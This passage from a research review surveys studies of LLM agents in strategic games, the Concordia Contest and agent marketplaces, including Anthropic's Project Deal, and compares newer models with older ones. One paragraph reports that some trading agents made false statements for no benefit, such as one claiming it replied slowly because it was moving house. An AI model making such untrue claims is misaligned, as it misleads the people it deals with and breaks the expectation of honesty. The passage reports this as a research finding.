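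*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured this gap in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models played repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity. They calculated what the language model would have earned by choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate.

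The best reply would have earned more than Llama's play in about 95% of games. Llama captured only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, although its internal activity contained enough information to achieve nearly all of the remaining improvement.

The probe shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it as a belief. For these opponents, that information may be little more than a count of past moves. However, the models showed the same gap when asked to state their estimates in words. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' moves a great deal but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

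The prompt for these games asked for only a single letter, so agents that reason in writing before each move may do better. The opponents never responded to the model, so these games can't show how the gap between a model's prediction of its partner's move and its own choice affects cooperation. Still, asking an agent what it expects its partner to do is not a reliable way to predict what the agent itself will do.

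### New partners and open-ended settings

Real agents will also meet partners and situations that their developers never tried. The Concordia Contest, held with the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested how agents handle this. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams wrote programs that managed an agent's memory and prompts, and all the agents used the same model, Gemma 2 9B. A game master ran each story in text and decided what happened after each action.

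The five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. In some versions, most players were copies of the team's agent, and in others most were unfamiliar agents. Teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers judged them on 14 new ones.

Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a baseline agent built to act rationally. Scores were typically 0.1 to 0.2 lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

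Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. Researchers who adjust a prompt until agents cooperate in one game may have the same problem. But Gemma 2 9B was small even in 2024 and sometimes produced irrelevant text, so the low scores are weak evidence about stronger models.

### Agents that trade for people

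Marketplaces bring further difficulties, because an agent first has to find out what its options are. *CoopEval* listed every possible payoff in its agents' prompts. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, customers' agents had to search a simulated market, ask businesses about prices and services, and choose an offer. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. An agent earned the order's value to its customer minus the price, but a purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

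When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves. Customers' total gains also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

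Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. This weakness is unrelated to how cooperative a model is, and a payoff table couldn't reveal it because the table presents every option at once.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated without further human input. In the version that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

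Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison, and in two of them each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more on average than those with Haiku agents, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so people with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

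Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on prices or sales once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. By contrast, one sentence about the goal nearly eliminated wasted contributions from two models in the experiments of Huynh and colleagues. An instruction can directly determine which action an agent picks from a short list, but the result of a negotiation also depends on skill and on the other side. Anthropic's study also had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

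The agents sometimes made false statements for no apparent benefit. One wrote that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a human online. Researchers looking for deception in markets will have to distinguish such false statements from lies that serve a purpose.

The marketplace studies took place under friendly conditions, with colleagues trading spare belongings using $100 each from their employer. Neither study included a matrix game, so neither can show whether a model's behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma predicts how it trades.

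The Concordia Contest comes closer to testing whether agents' results in small games predict their results elsewhere. In its reality-show setting, agents talked and then played Prisoner's Dilemmas and similar games, and the same agents also took part in the haggling and strike scenarios. But the main analysis by Smith and colleagues compares scenarios and skills, and doesn't correlate the two sets of results. A proper test would need many different models, because a correlation across four or five would be too uncertain to be useful. It would also have to score cooperation separately from competence. Otherwise, a model that simply follows instructions well could do well in both tasks and make the small game look more informative than it is.

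### When newer models replace the old ones

Developers replace models faster than researchers can study them. Two studies may get different results because of the prompt rather than the model, so studies that tested old and new models under the same rules provide the most useful evidence.

In three of the studies described earlier, newer models came closer than GPT-4o to the theoretically best play for a player who wants the most points. They defected in *CoopEval*'s single-round dilemmas, managed the adapted fishery more efficiently and bid almost exactly what an item was worth to them in second-price auctions. Claims from 2023 to 2025 that language models cooperate in single-round games or can't manage a shared resource therefore need a date and a model name. Models acting as sellers that can't communicate have continued to set high prices from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but this is consistent with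 theory when sellers meet repeatedly.

Models still differ widely, as they did in Affonso's study, when theory allows several outcomes or the prompt states no goal. Successive models from one company can also behave very differently. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Behaviour in the last round has changed too. Teo saw no last-round drop in Qwen 2.5's contributions, but notes that the models in Affonso's study switched to defection at the end of a game with a known length.

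The finding that agents are sensitive to wording has remained true for longer than most of the cooperation rates. Wording affected how readily GPT-4 forgave a defection in 2023 and how accurately Claude Sonnet 5 bid in auctions in 2026.
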